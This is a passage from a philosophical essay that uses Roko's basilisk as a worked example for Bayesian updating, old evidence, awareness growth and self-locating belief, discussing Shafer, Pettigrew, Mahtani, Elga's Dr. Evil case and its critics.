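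A person who hears about the basilisk from a friend is in much the same position as the dealer. The friend may mention dangers only after looking into them and becoming convinced, or may repeat whatever has recently frightened him. The likelihood ratio would differ between these two cases even if the friend told the story in the same words.

Shafer (2021) goes further in *On the History and Limitations of Probability Updating*, arguing that updating on a piece of information is legitimate only if a protocol set out in advance included it among the things one might learn. Bayesians often reply that people should condition on everything they have learned, including the fact that they learned it. Shafer answers that this would require a probability model of a person's entire learning process, which is often impossible.

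His objection has some force here, since readers don't assign a prior probability to each article a magazine might contain. The figure of 1.2 is a guess about a process that no one has modelled. A hearer can still check how much the answer depends on that guess. If she thinks the ratio is between 0.8 and 1.5, her credence should be between about 0.0008 and 0.0015, and no value in that range would justify a large change of mind.

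### Stories that spread because they are frightening

People also overestimate the likelihood ratio when they forget how easily a false alarm could have reached them. Suppose a parent reads in a school chat group that a man in a white van has been trying to abduct children. Her prior credence that such a man existed was 0.001, and if he existed, she would have heard about him with probability 0.9. She assumes that nobody would post such a warning without good reason, so she puts the probability of reading one at 0.001 if no such man exists. The likelihood ratio is then 900, and her credence rises to about 0.47.

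Then she remembers that a similar warning goes round the group every few years, and that no one has ever confirmed one. The probability that she would read such a warning if it were false might better be put at 0.3. That lowers the ratio to 3 and her credence to about 0.003. The warning is just as alarming, but parents pass on alarming warnings whether or not they are true.

Something similar probably applies to the basilisk. People may repeat it because it is frightening and because a website banned it, and both reasons would apply equally in a world that never contains such an AI. Even the ban is weak evidence for H, because the distress Yudkowsky cited didn't depend on whether the AI would ever exist.

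This kind of selection also distorts a person's picture of a whole subject. Thomas describes a woman who fishes with a net that has six-inch holes. Every fish she catches is longer than six inches, so her catch gives her little or no evidence about how many smaller fish there are. Likewise, someone whose friends repeat only alarming predictions about AI can't infer from what they hear that most predictions are alarming.

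But Thomas adds that if Sarah knows someone designed the net to catch every fish in the pond, its large holes are evidence that there are no small fish. The reason for a filter can be informative in the same way. If a friend passes on only alarming stories because he has carefully checked all the others and found them false, his selection deserves more attention.

### Counting the same evidence twice

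Suppose two employees call the shopkeeper whose smoke alarm has gone off, and both are only repeating the alert she has already received. Her credence in a fire should stay at 0.087, because all three messages come from one alarm. If she mistakenly multiplied her odds by 95 for her own alert and again for each call, her credence would rise to about 0.999.

Retellings of the basilisk largely go back to one post from 2010. A person who hears the story from ten friends and applies the ratio of 1.2 each time will raise her credence from 0.001 to about 0.006. But if all ten read the same article, they give her little more evidence than one of them would.

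Fame can lead to the same error in a less obvious way. Suppose someone knows that the basilisk is famous and takes this as a sign of wide interest in AI, so she raises her credence in H from 0.001 to 0.0012. Later she notices that she has heard of the idea herself and applies the ratio again, which gives 0.00144. The second update is a mistake because she has already counted the idea's fame, and people are likely to hear of a famous idea whether or not it is true.

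### The problem of old evidence

Someone who has known about the basilisk for years may wonder how to count that fact at all. She is certain that she has heard of it, so P(A) is now 1, and conditioning on A leaves every credence where it was:

P(H given A) = P(H and A) / P(A) = P(H)

The philosopher Clark Glymour raised this difficulty, now known as the problem of old evidence, in 1980. Eva and Hartmann (2019), in *On the Origins of Old Evidence*, explain it with the standard example from physics. Astronomers had long known of an anomaly in Mercury's orbit. When Einstein showed that general relativity accounted for it, physicists regarded this as important support for the theory. Taken literally, the formula implies that the anomaly could not support the theory at all, since everyone was already certain the anomaly existed.

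Some Bayesians think the problem rests on a mistake. In *Bayesians Can Learn from Old Data*, Jefferys says Glymour's argument contains an elementary error. According to an appendix to *The Epistemic Value of Novel Predictive Success in Scientific and Criminal Investigations* (2025), Glymour mistakenly considered a single hypothesis instead of comparing it with its rivals, and he overlooked the subjunctive character of conditional probabilities. On this view, P(E given H) is how probable the evidence would be if H were true, which a person can estimate even when she knows that the evidence has occurred.

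The philosopher Colin Howson proposed a related solution, in which we imagine removing the evidence from what a person knows and then work out how much it would add. Eva and Hartmann reject this proposal, partly because of an objection from Ellery Eells. He pointed out that there may be no definite answer to what the person would otherwise have believed, and that in some cases nobody would have formulated the hypothesis without the evidence. This is especially a problem when applying Howson's proposal to the basilisk, because most people who had never heard of it would have had no credence in H at all.

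A hearer can decide whether to apply the ratio of 1.2 by asking how she arrived at her present credence. If she settled on 0.001 by thinking about how people build machines and what they want from them, without considering the story's popularity, she can apply the ratio once. If the 0.001 already takes the story's popularity into account, applying the ratio would count it twice. She may not remember which she did, but an error of a fifth is small compared with the uncertainty in the 0.001 itself.

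Eva and Hartmann argue that old evidence confirms a hypothesis when people become more confident that only that hypothesis can explain the evidence. General relativity did well by this standard because no other theory at the time satisfactorily explained Mercury's orbit. H does badly, since people's taste for frightening stories can explain why the basilisk spread even if no threat-maker exists.

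### The argument and the fact of being told

People who tell others about a threat usually give an argument for it, and that argument can deserve weight even if being told does not. Suppose a woman knows that her cellar floor is 11 metres above sea level and that the nearby river once rose to 12 metres, but has never compared the two figures. A stranger calling at randomly chosen houses points out that her cellar could flood. Because he chose her house at random, his visit is no evidence about her cellar. The comparison still gives her a good reason to expect flooding, and she can check it herself instead of relying on his judgement. If the argument had been too technical for her to follow, his expertise would have mattered a great deal.

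Standard Bayesian theory has trouble describing what she learned. It treats a rational person as already knowing every logical consequence of her beliefs, so no argument could teach her anything. Sprenger (2015), in *A Novel Solution to the Problem of Old Evidence*, reviews several proposals from 1983 that drop this assumption. They allow a person to be uncertain whether a theory accounts for a known fact, and to become more confident in the theory on discovering that it does. Einstein, for example, learned that his theory accounted for Mercury's orbit, which was already known. Sprenger criticizes the conditions that some of these proposals rely on, but agrees that such discoveries can reasonably change a person's credence.

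As with other evidence, the possible changes in credence from examining an argument must balance when weighted by their probability. Suppose a reader knows that Roko gave an argument for H but hasn't examined it, and she thinks it has a 10% chance of holding up. If it does, her credence will rise to 0.0055. If it doesn't, she will have lost one of the better reasons for believing H, and her credence will fall to 0.0005. Her present credence should then be 0.1 × 0.0055 + 0.9 × 0.0005 = 0.001. She has no reason to raise it merely because the argument exists, and examining the argument will probably lower it.

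How an argument reaches someone can still matter. A friend who wanted to frighten her would choose the most persuasive case for H and leave out the objections. Clever people can also produce plausible arguments for false conclusions, especially when many of them are looking for one. If she finds an argument convincing but can't verify every step, she should consider how likely she would have been to meet one this good if H were false. She needs this estimate less when she can test the premises directly. Roko's argument depends on claims about what a future AI would have reason to do, and a reader can examine those claims without knowing how she came across his post.

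## Meeting a possibility for the first time

The calculations in the last section all updated an existing credence in H. Someone who has never heard of anything like the basilisk has no credence in H to update. When she first reads about it, she becomes aware of a possibility that her earlier credences did not cover. Philosophers call this change awareness growth.

Ordinary conditioning cannot describe the moment when someone first meets a possibility. Steele and Stefánsson, in *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness*, break conditioning into two requirements. After learning that a proposition E is true, a person must be certain of E, and her credences conditional on E must be the same as before. Both requirements assume that she had already considered E. A magazine reader who meets the basilisk for the first time has added a possibility to her list, not learned that one already on it is true.

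She can't solve this problem by conditioning on having heard of the basilisk. Before she opened the magazine, she had no credence in "I will read about an AI that punishes people who knew about it and did not help", because she would have had to consider such an AI to have one. She might have had a credence in something vaguer, such as "I will read something unsettling today", but conditioning on that would not tell her what to think of H. She can use the likelihood ratio for having heard only once she has some credence in H to apply it to.

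### No credence and zero credence

Suppose a man reads for the first time about radon, a radioactive gas that seeps out of some kinds of rock and can build up in cellars. He had not been worried about the air in his cellar, but now he thinks there is, say, a 1 in 50 chance that it is dangerous. The air has not changed, even though he feels as if his risk has gone up. A surveyor who knew the local rock would have given the same estimate before and after the man read about radon. If anything, the man is safer, because he now knows he can buy a test.

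He feels this way because he is treating his earlier calm as a probability estimate of zero. Schipper (2025), in *Confidence in the Prior and Reverse Bayesianism*, distinguishes giving an event probability zero from being unaware of it. Someone who gives an event probability zero is certain that it won't happen and would bet everything she owns against it, whereas someone who is unaware of the event is equally unaware of the possibility that it won't happen, so she has no opinion either way. The man had never thought about radon in the cellar, so he would not have bet his house that there was none.

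The two states also differ in how they can change. If P(H) is zero, then P(H and E) is zero for any evidence E, so conditioning can never raise the credence above zero. A person who had never heard of the basilisk didn't start from zero, so giving it a credence of 0.0001 now is not an infinitely large jump.

Reading about the basilisk, though, increases a person's actual risk if the threat-maker targets only people who know about the threat, but not if it targets everyone. She may feel the same shock as she reads in either case, so she can't tell from the shock whether her risk has changed.

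### A reserve for unconsidered possibilities

People can prepare for possibilities they haven't thought of by reserving some credence for them. Suppose a woman takes it for granted that a superintelligent AI will exist one day, and has thought of two ways it might treat people alive now. Her credence is 0.6 that it will ignore them and 0.3 that it will help them. She gives the remaining 0.1 to "something else". Philosophers call this kind of possibility a catch-all. *The Nature of Awareness Growth* (de Canson, 2024) traces the term to Abner Shimony.

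Then the woman reads about the basilisk. "Something else" already covered it, so she splits that catch-all and gives a small part of its probability to H. These numbers are invented.

| What the AI does | Credence before | Credence after |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores people alive now | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Helps them | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Punishes those who knew and did not help (H) | none of its own | 0.0001 |
| Something else | 0.1 | 0.0999 |

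The first two possibilities keep their credences, so their ratio is still 2 to 1. The 0.0001 comes out of credence that the woman had already given to things she couldn't name. De Canson describes awareness growth as an increase in discernment. The woman used to lump all the unfamiliar possibilities together, and now she can tell one apart from the rest.

The catch-all also limits her credence in H. However alarming the story is, she can't give H more than 0.1 without lowering her credence in one of the possibilities she had already considered, and she would need a reason to do that. The 0.1 also has to cover every other idea she hasn't met yet, and a thousand ideas at 0.0001 each would use all of it.

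*How Should your Beliefs Change When your Awareness Grows?* (Pettigrew, 2022) describes what can happen to someone who reserves no credence for possibilities she hasn't thought of. Suppose you are sure that your friend Jan is a liberal, a centrist or a conservative, and your credence in each is 1/3. You would then pay £1 for a bet that pays £3 if she is a liberal, and the same for each of the other two. If she is any of the three, you get back the £3 you spent. If she is a leftist, which you hadn't considered, you lose all of it. Anyone who divides all her credence among possibilities that don't cover everything will likewise accept a set of bets that can lose her money but can't make her any.

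Critics of the catch-all doubt that anyone could assign it a sensible probability. The philosopher Wesley Salmon, whom de Canson quotes, wrote of its "utter intractability". A scientist can compare two theories by how well each fits the evidence, but "some theory that nobody has thought of" makes no predictions to compare. Steele and Stefánsson add that a person would need some grasp of the complete set of possibilities to know what is left over after the ones she can name, and it is hard to see how she could have that grasp.

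De Canson replies that a person can know useful things about a possibility without being able to describe it. She imagines someone who has heard only of novels and poetry and receives a wrapped book from a friend. If the friend loves experimental literature, he has good reason to think the book is neither. Likewise, a physicist who knows how many theories physicists have abandoned in the past has some reason to expect that they will abandon the current ones too. Ordinary hypotheses can be just as difficult to assess. A layperson who hears that the leading candidates in fundamental physics are supersymmetry and quantum gravity may understand neither any better than "other".

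She also argues that standard Bayesians need a catch-all even if they never learn anything new. The rules of probability require anyone with a credence in "it is a novel or poetry" to also have a credence in its negation, which here is the catch-all.

This supports having a catch-all more than it helps the woman decide how large it should be, or how much of it a new idea should get. She may know that people have often failed to foresee what a technology would do, which would justify giving the catch-all a probability well above zero. But she couldn't work out from this how much of the 0.1 belongs to a machine that punishes people for failing to help build it. She has to think about H itself to arrive at 0.0001.

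### Keeping the old proportions

Now suppose the woman had kept nothing back, and had credences of 2/3 that the AI will ignore people and 1/3 that it will help them. The credence for H must then come from those two. The economists Karni and Vierø (2013), in *Reverse Bayesianism*, proposed a theory of how beliefs should change in such cases. Its main rule is that the ratio between the probabilities of any two old possibilities, A and B, stays the same:

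new P(A) / new P(B) = old P(A) / old P(B)

If H gets 0.0001, the other two share the remaining 0.9999 in the ratio 2 to 1, which gives them 0.6666 and 0.3333. The woman with a catch-all also followed this rule, but her credences in the first two possibilities didn't have to fall.

Steele and Stefánsson illustrate the appeal of the rule with a trip to the cinema. You don't know which foreign film is showing, but you think it is twice as likely to be in German as in French. You have considered only thrillers and comedies, and then you realise that it could be a drama, which seems to be no reason to change your mind about the language. In later work, Karni and Vierø explain that a person's attitudes to risk also stay the same in their theory, so we can infer something about her later preferences from her earlier ones.

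The rule has to be limited to possibilities that exclude each other and are stated without "not". Otherwise it would also apply to "the AI will ignore people" and "the AI will not ignore people". Since the credences in these two must add up to 1, keeping their ratio would keep both unchanged. Keeping the ratio between ignoring and helping would then keep the credence in helping unchanged as well, leaving no credence for H.

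Schipper points out that the rule does not determine how much credence a new possibility should get. In his example, you draw balls from an urn and expect red with probability 1/2, blue with probability 1/4 and some new colour with probability 1/4. After you draw a green ball, you might split the last quarter into 1/16 for green and 3/16 for colours you still haven't seen. Many other splits would also preserve the ratio of red to blue.

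This seriously limits the rule's usefulness to anyone who wants to know how worried to be. A reader who panics and gives H a credence of 0.5, leaving 1/3 for "ignores" and 1/6 for "helps", follows the rule as faithfully as one who gives H 0.0001.

Karni and Vierø (2016) extend the theory to people who expect to discover consequences they can't yet imagine, and represent their beliefs about how likely such a discovery is. These beliefs partly serve as a catch-all. Karni, Valenzuela-Stookey and Vierø (2020) also extend the theory, by letting a discovery rule out a possibility that the person used to take seriously.

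### When the new possibility bears on the old ones

Sometimes a new possibility gives a person good reason to change the relative probabilities of the old ones. In one of Steele and Stefánsson's counterexamples, a man sees his partner go into his best friend's house on an evening when she had said she would be working late. He becomes convinced that they are having an affair rather than just being warm friends. Then someone suggests something he hadn't thought of, that they might be planning a surprise party for his birthday. This new possibility makes an affair less likely relative to friendship.

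Another of their examples comes from physics. Before Einstein, physicists could ask whether the measured speed of light depended on how fast the observer was moving, but they had never considered the special theory of relativity. Once they considered and accepted it, they also changed their relative confidence in the answers to that question.

The same thing can happen when a person only divides up possibilities she already had. Suppose the cinema-goer realises that the film's language might be easy or difficult. She thinks the owner is simple-minded and would pick a film with easy language, which she associates with thrillers. She therefore becomes more confident that the film is a thriller and less confident that it is a comedy.

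Hearing about the basilisk could have a similar effect. The story assumes that a future AI would take an interest in people who lived before it. If the woman finds that plausible, she might also think the AI more likely to help such people and less likely to ignore them. Her credence that it will help them might rise from 0.3 to 0.35, and her credence that it will ignore them might fall from 0.6 to 0.55, even if she gives H itself only 0.0001.

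Defenders of the rule can answer by dividing the change into two steps. The person first becomes aware of the new possibility and keeps the old ratios, then learns something that changes those ratios. Steele and Stefánsson find this artificial because nothing would explain the second step. Their objection is fair in the cinema case but weaker for the basilisk, because people who tell that story usually include an argument, which can explain why the listener reconsiders.

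Another defence is that the old propositions have changed their meaning, so that "they are having an affair" is a different proposition once the man has thought of the party. Steele and Stefánsson reply that this preserves the rule but makes it much less interesting. If learning anything new could change the old propositions, the rule would place few limits on anyone.

*Awareness growth and dispositional attitudes* (Mahtani, 2020) presents a more difficult problem through two cases. In the first, you are staying with Bob, a tenant who shares a flat with his landlord, and you hear someone singing in the shower. You think Bob and the landlord are equally likely to be the singer. Then you realise there might be another tenant. In the second, someone is about to toss a fair coin. You believe the tails side always shows a lion, and then you learn that some coins show Stonehenge instead.

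The numbers in the last column below are invented, but they follow the pattern that Mahtani thinks is reasonable.

| Case | Possibility | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singer | Landlord | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Singer | Bob | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Singer | Another tenant | not considered | 0.2 |
| Coin | Heads | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Coin | Tails with a lion | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Coin | Tails with Stonehenge | not considered | 0.1 |

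In the shower case, the landlord and Bob stay equally likely, while the probability that the singer is a tenant rises from 0.5 to 0.6. In the coin case, heads and tails stay equally likely, and some of the lion's probability goes to Stonehenge. But the two cases have the same logical structure. If you kept every old ratio, "Bob" and "a tenant" would stay equally likely, which would leave no credence for another tenant. Stonehenge would likewise get none. Some ratios therefore have to change, and Mahtani argues that no formal rule could identify which ones should change in both cases.

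Someone who hears of a new way AI could be dangerous faces the same choice. Suppose a man's credence that a future AI will do great harm is 0.05, and he has only thought of accidents. He then hears about deliberate punishment and gives it a credence of 0.0001. If he treats the new possibility like the extra tenant, his credence in great harm rises to 0.0501. If he treats it like Stonehenge, the total stays at 0.05 and his credence in an accident falls to 0.0499.

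Which of these is right depends on how he arrived at the 0.05. If he added up the probabilities of all the ways he could think of, he left one out and should add it. If he relied on something more general, such as how often people lose control of powerful technologies, the 0.05 may already have included dangers he couldn't name. The story would then give him a more detailed picture of the same overall risk.

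Mahtani's own explanation is that people have attitudes toward possibilities they have never consciously considered. Suppose the singer in the shower shouts something that reveals he is another tenant. A guest on her first visit to what looks like shared accommodation would be only mildly surprised. A close friend who had stayed in the small flat many times would be astonished. Neither had consciously considered that there might be another tenant, so Mahtani concludes that their reactions differ because they already had different attitudes toward that possibility.

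On this view, a person who has just heard of the basilisk could ask how surprised she would have been to learn it was real. This may help her rule out a credence of 0.5, but it probably won't help her choose between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 10 million, since she would have been astonished either way. Mahtani also leaves aside cases involving radically new concepts, and for some readers a superintelligent AI that tries to influence the past might be such a concept.

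Roussos (2024), in *Awareness revision and belief extension*, responds to her examples by separating two stages. A person first revises their picture of what the possibilities are, then extends their credences to the new ones. Roussos argues that philosophers need a theory of the first stage before they can state a rule like reverse Bayesianism for the second. In the coin case, the first stage would presumably include recognising that the lion and Stonehenge are two designs for the same side of a coin. This stage seems the right place to look for the difference between the two cases, although that means the ratio rule isn't enough by itself.

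### Starting again

Pettigrew allows people even more freedom. He takes six Bayesian arguments for conditioning on new evidence and applies them to awareness growth. The six agree about how to respond to new evidence, but they support three different rules for responding to new possibilities. One rule places no limits on the new credences, one places modest limits, and one is implausibly strict.

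He concludes that a person's old credences constrain her new ones only as long as she still trusts the old ones. Learning that her list of possibilities was incomplete can end that trust. She may then ask what credences she would have started with if she had known all the possibilities, and update those on everything she has learned since.

In his own counterexample to reverse Bayesianism, you know nothing about Jan's politics, so you assign a credence of 1/3 each to liberal, centrist and conservative. Then you learn that liberals divide into ordoliberals and classical liberals. You might reasonably assign 1/4 to each of the four positions, which raises your credence that Jan is a liberal from 1/3 to 1/2. This changes the ratio of liberal to centrist from 1:1 to 2:1.

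Applied carelessly, this reasoning would make the basilisk look very probable. A reader who had given 1/2 each to "ignores" and "helps" would now give 1/3 to "punishes". The storyteller could then raise the total for punishment to 1/2 merely by dividing it into two categories, pain and imprisonment.

Pettigrew considers a version of this worry, that the two kinds of liberal are only subcategories. He replies that politicians argue over what counts as a separate political position, so the usual way of grouping them doesn't show how common each one is. That may be right about politics. But his example also depends on your having no relevant information about Jan, whereas most readers know something about how people build machines and how seldom invented dangers turn out to be real. They have no reason to treat every item on the list as equally likely.

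Pettigrew's account helps explain why a first encounter with the basilisk can be so upsetting. He compares awareness growth to meeting a sceptical hypothesis, such as Descartes' malicious demon, for the first time. The philosopher Stanley Cavell wrote of the vertigo, terror or anxiety this can cause. Pettigrew thinks this happens partly because a person suddenly stops trusting beliefs she had taken for granted. Some people who were distressed by the basilisk even though they thought it was probably silly may have had a similar experience.

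In most cases, however, the loss of trust is limited to one subject. When you learn that Jan might be a leftist, you may rethink her politics, but not what you had for breakfast or how many white rhinos are left in the wild. A reader of the basilisk story may likewise have reason to reconsider her views about future AI, but not everything else she believes.

Schipper shows that even a small doubt about your old credences can lead to a large change. Suppose you are 90% confident that the right split between two possibilities is 50:50, and 10% confident that it is 2 to 1. You adopt the most probable view, so you start with 50:50. Then you become aware of a further distinction, and there are ten ways to extend the first view to cover it but only one way to extend the second. If the ten share the 90% equally, each gets 9%. The single extension of the second view keeps the full 10% and is now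 the most probable, so you switch to it.

This happens only because you adopt a single view instead of averaging them all. If you averaged them, your credence in the first possibility would be 0.9 × 1/2 + 0.1 × 2/3, or about 0.517, both before and after. If one new idea has overturned a person's whole outlook, she might check whether she has made a similar switch.

### Surprises and vivid stories

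Economists have begun to test how people respond to the unforeseen. *Revising beliefs in light of unforeseen events* (Becker, Melkonyan and colleagues, 2025) found that people eventually abandoned their model of the old world for a very different one when a complete change of regime was possible. *Revising Beliefs in Light of the Unforeseen*, a summary of the same research, reports that people did not systematically depart from reverse Bayesianism when the new world kept elements of the old one.

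An earlier version, a discussion paper also called *Reverse Bayesianism*, describes two preregistered experiments. Participants did not seem to expect an unknown event when it was reasonably unforeseeable. If magazine readers are similar, many of them will have given little or no credence to a catch-all before they heard of the basilisk. Any credence they then give the basilisk must come from possibilities they had already named, which could make the new idea feel more disruptive than it should.

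These results may not apply to a frightening story, because the experiments concern unforeseen events that took place, whereas a person who hears about the basilisk has not seen a threat-maker. Schipper and Ma also tested whether people's attitudes to risk stay the same when their awareness grows. They found no evidence that these attitudes change, but they had only added outcomes to lotteries. Schipper notes that they did not test the kind of experience that changes a person's outlook.

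Thinking about a possibility can change a person's credence in it even if she receives no new evidence. Mahtani observes that the credence can rise or fall. Someone may become more convinced of something by considering it consciously, or may bring a deeply held belief to mind in therapy and then dismiss it. Whether the change is reasonable depends on what the person discovered by thinking.

Suppose a householder puts the chance that her cellar will flood this year at 0.02. A friend asks her to list the ways it could happen, and she gives 0.01 to the river, 0.01 to a burst pipe and 0.01 to a blocked drain. Ignoring the small chance of two at once, these add up to 0.03. She may have forgotten the drain when she made her first estimate, in which case the higher figure is an improvement. Or she may be giving each cause too high a probability because she has just pictured it. Her credences are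 inconsistent until she changes one of these figures, and she can't tell which to change from the list alone. She could check by thinking just as carefully about reasons the cellar might stay dry.

A reader who has spent an evening imagining the basilisk can do something similar. She may have good reason to raise her credence in H if she has thought of a previously overlooked way that such a machine could come about. Merely picturing the punishment more clearly gives her no new reason to believe that anyone will carry it out.

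Adding detail to the story can't make it more probable either. Suppose her credence in H is 0.0001. Someone retells the story and adds that people will build the AI within fifty years, which she gives a probability of 0.2 if H is true, and that the AI will punish people by imprisoning them, which she gives a probability of 0.1 if the rest is true. Her credence in the whole story should be 0.0001 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.000002, or 1 in 500,000. The longer version may be easier to picture, but it is fifty times less likely than H alone.

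## Copies, simulations and doubt about which person one is

So far, the analysis has assumed that the hearer knows who she is, even if she doubts that a threat-maker will ever exist. Some versions of the basilisk challenge that assumption by supposing that the AI will make copies of the people who knew about it, with their memories. The hearer may then wonder whether she is already a copy.

A self-locating belief is a belief about who, where or when one is. A passenger who wakes up on a train may know the whole timetable and still not know which station she is at. Similarly, a hearer could know exactly which copies exist and still not know whether she is one of them.

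### Dr. Evil and his duplicate

The standard case comes from Adam Elga's *Defeating Dr. Evil with self-locating belief* (2004). Dr. Evil is about to destroy the Earth from an impregnable base on the moon when he receives a message from the Philosophy Defense Force (PDF). The PDF has created a duplicate of him, called Dup, in a replica of the base. Dup has exactly the same experiences as Dr. Evil, including reading this message. If Dup surrenders within ten minutes, the PDF will treat him well. Otherwise it will torture him.

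The argument that Dr. Evil should surrender has four premises:

- The message is true. Dr. Evil knows that the PDF never sends false or misleading messages.
- Nothing in the reader's experience shows whether he is Dr. Evil or Dup, since both are having the same experience.
- He should therefore have a credence of 1/2 that he is Dup.
- His plans are not worth a 50% risk of torture.

The conclusion doesn't depend on the figure being exactly 1/2. Suppose torture would be ten times as bad for him as giving up his plans. Refusing harms him only if he is Dup, and surrendering harms him only if he is Dr. Evil. He should then surrender if his credence that he is Dup is above 1/11, or about 0.09.

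The third premise follows from an indifference principle: "Similar centered worlds deserve equal credence." A centered world is a possible world with one person and one time picked out, like a map with a "you are here" arrow. Two centered worlds are similar if they differ only in which person or time is picked out, and the people picked out couldn't tell their situations apart.

Elga uses the case of O'Leary to answer the objection that Dr. Evil remembers being Dr. Evil, and that people should normally trust their memories. O'Leary is locked in the boot of his car overnight and knows that he will wake briefly at 1:00 and again at 2:00, by which time he will have forgotten the first waking. When he wakes at 1:00 he remembers no earlier waking, but he would remember none at 2:00 either, so he can't tell the time from memory. Dup likewise has all of Dr. Evil's memories, so the reader of the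 message can trust them as a record of what happened to Dr. Evil but can't tell from them whether it happened to him.

The principle applies only to people in the same possible world, so it doesn't help settle whether any duplicates exist. Elga rejects as absurd the stronger claim that if a brain in a vat in another possible world would have the same experiences as you, you should think it equally likely that you are that brain.

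The case supports the basilisk argument only to a limited extent, because Dr. Evil is sure that Dup exists. He is sure because the PDF is always truthful, and no one who tells the basilisk story has a record like that. If a hearer's credence that a threat-maker has copied her once is 0.001, her credence that she is the copy should be 0.0005. If she instead has the same credence that the threat-maker has made 99 copies, her credence that she is one of them should be 0.00099. It cannot exceed 0.001 however many copies are supposed, unless the number of copies is itself a reason to think that they exist.

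Elga was uneasy about his conclusion. Dr. Evil could have protected himself in advance by installing hundreds of brains in vats, all with his experiences and all facing torture if they surrendered. With 300 such brains, the reader of the message would be more than 99% confident that he was one of them, and so should refuse to surrender. The PDF could then make thousands of brains that faced torture for refusing, and Dr. Evil could reply with millions. Elga disliked the thought that the fate of the Earth might depend on a "brain race".

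### Whether the credence must be one half

Equal credence seems natural, but Elga wanted to prove that it was required. In his argument, researchers duplicate a man called Al while he sleeps. They also toss a coin that has a 10% chance of landing heads, and the result makes no difference to the duplication. In the morning, Al and the duplicate both wake up, unable to tell which of them they are. Elga makes three claims about the credences Al should have:

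1. His credence in heads should be 0.1.
2. His credence in heads, supposing that he is Al, should also be 0.1.
3. His credence in heads should still be 0.1 on the supposition that either the coin landed heads and he is Al, or it landed tails and he is the duplicate.

The second claim implies that "tails and I am Al" is nine times as probable as "heads and I am Al", and the third implies the same of "tails and I am the duplicate". The two tails possibilities are therefore equally probable, and since their probabilities add up to 0.9, each gets 0.45. "Heads and I am Al" gets one ninth of that, 0.05, so his total credence that he is Al is 0.5.

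Elga defends the third claim, the controversial one, by changing the story so that only one of the two wakes up. If the coin lands heads, the researchers put the duplicate into a coma, and if it lands tails, they put Al into one. Elga thinks that whoever wakes has learned nothing about the coin, so his credence in heads should stay at 0.1. If he could trust his memories of being Al, he should conclude that the coin had landed heads. But the duplicate would reason the same way, and the duplicate wakes nine times out of ten.

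Azhar, Guth and Namjoo (2021), in *A Bayesian View on the Dr. Evil Scenario*, argue that this defence is circular. The man who wakes is no longer sure who he is, and he knows that his identity now goes together with the result of the toss. If his credence that he was Al would have been p had both of them woken, then his credence in heads should be

0.1p / [0.1p + 0.9(1 − p)]

If p is 0.5, this comes to 0.1, as the third claim requires. But if p is 0.9, it comes to 0.09 / 0.18 = 0.5. The third claim therefore holds only for someone who already thinks he is equally likely to be Al or the duplicate, which is what the argument was supposed to prove.

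In correspondence with Azhar and colleagues, Elga replied that the argument is not circular if one accepts the third claim as a premise because it is plausible in its own right. They agreed that this would avoid circularity, but did not find the claim plausible in its own right. One could try to support it by imagining 1,000 repetitions of the coma experiment. About 100 would come up heads, so people who woke and bet on heads at odds suited to a 10% chance would break even as a group. This seems a good reason to accept the claim, but it gives the duplicate's bets the same weight as Al's, which someone who rejected indifference might refuse to do.

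The Dr. Evil case depends little on this dispute. Azhar and colleagues think equal credence is a reasonable default when there is no evidence either way, and agree that Dr. Evil should surrender. *On the significance of Wigner's Friend in contexts beyond quantum foundations* (2024) likewise treats the principle as resting on assumptions about what is plausible, because the laws of probability do not imply it.

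Defaults of this kind can give different probabilities depending on which values one treats as equally likely. *Against Self-Location* (2024) illustrates this known weakness, called Bertrand's paradox, with a needle lying at an unknown angle between 0 and 90 degrees from the vertical. If all angles are equally likely, the probability that the angle is below 60 degrees is 2/3. But one could instead treat all vertical distances between the needle's two ends as equally likely. An angle below 60 degrees means that this distance is more than half the needle's length, so the probability becomes 1/2. The paradox seems not to affect Dr. Evil, because there are exactly two people he could be, but a similar choice arises when someone has to decide which people to count.

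### Risk, uncertainty and infinitely many duplicates

Weatherson's main objection in *Should We Respond to Evil With Indifference?* (2005) is that some ignorance doesn't justify any precise probability. He borrows an old distinction from economics between risk and uncertainty. A roulette player has good reason to think that each of the 37 numbers is equally likely to come up, but nobody has that kind of reason for assigning an exact probability to a nuclear attack on an American city this century. Weatherson thinks that whether one is a duplicate is also a matter of uncertainty, since having no evidence for either answer is different from having evidence that the two are equally probable.

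Weatherson would represent Dr. Evil's opinion by a range of probabilities. Dr. Evil could give "I am Dr. Evil" and "I am Dup" the same range, such as 0.2 to 0.8, which treats them alike without assigning either a probability of 1/2. If torture is ten times as bad as losing his plans, he should still surrender, because every probability in his range for being Dup is above 1/11. But Weatherson also allows the range to run from 0 to 1, and then the calculation would not determine whether Dr. Evil should surrender.

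The same distinction leads Weatherson to reject the coma argument. He compares it to a bet on a horse race. Mack rolls a fair die to decide which of six horses to back, so Jane's credence that it landed on 2 is 1/6. When she hears Mack celebrating, she realises that the die landed on 2 if and only if horse 2 won. She knows nothing about the horses, so she has no precise probability for horse 2 winning and may no longer have one for the die landing on 2. Similarly, once the result of the coin toss would settle who he is, Al may lose his precise credence in heads. He has no reason to raise or lower it, but Weatherson denies that this is a reason to keep it the same.

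He also argues that indifference breaks down when there are infinitely many duplicates. Morgan learns that Dr. Evil has made infinitely many copies of her and numbered them from 0, writing each number invisibly on the left leg. If she gives every number the same credence, that credence must be zero, because infinitely many equal positive credences would add up to more than 1. Yet she is certain that she has some number. This violates countable additivity, a standard rule of probability which says that her credences in the separate numbers should add up to her credence that she has one of them, which is 1.

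Dr. Evil has also made all the copies immortal, and he wipes their memories every fifty years. An invisible number on the right leg records how many times this has happened. If Morgan learned that her left number was 57, she would be certain that her right number was larger, since only 58 of the infinitely many possible numbers are 57 or lower. But if she learned that her right number was 68, she would be certain that her left number was larger. She knows in advance that learning either number would make her certain that the other was larger.

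Weatherson doesn't regard this argument as conclusive, since some probability theorists reject countable additivity for independent reasons. A threat-maker with limited computing power would also make only a finite number of copies. But he gives another case, in which infinitely many copies are possible but have probability zero. Dr. Evil rolls a die and will torture his prisoner if it lands on 6. Otherwise he releases the prisoner, makes two duplicates and tells them the same story, and the number of new duplicates doubles each round until he rolls a 6. Each prisoner faces a 1 in 6 chance of torture. But if the process stops after one, two or three rounds, Dr. Evil tortures 1 of 1, 2 of 3 or 4 of 7 prisoners, so indifference makes torture more than 50% likely however many rounds there are. The two answers conflict because the process might never stop. Anyone who relies on indifference about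 copies should therefore be wary of stories in which the number of copies has no upper limit.

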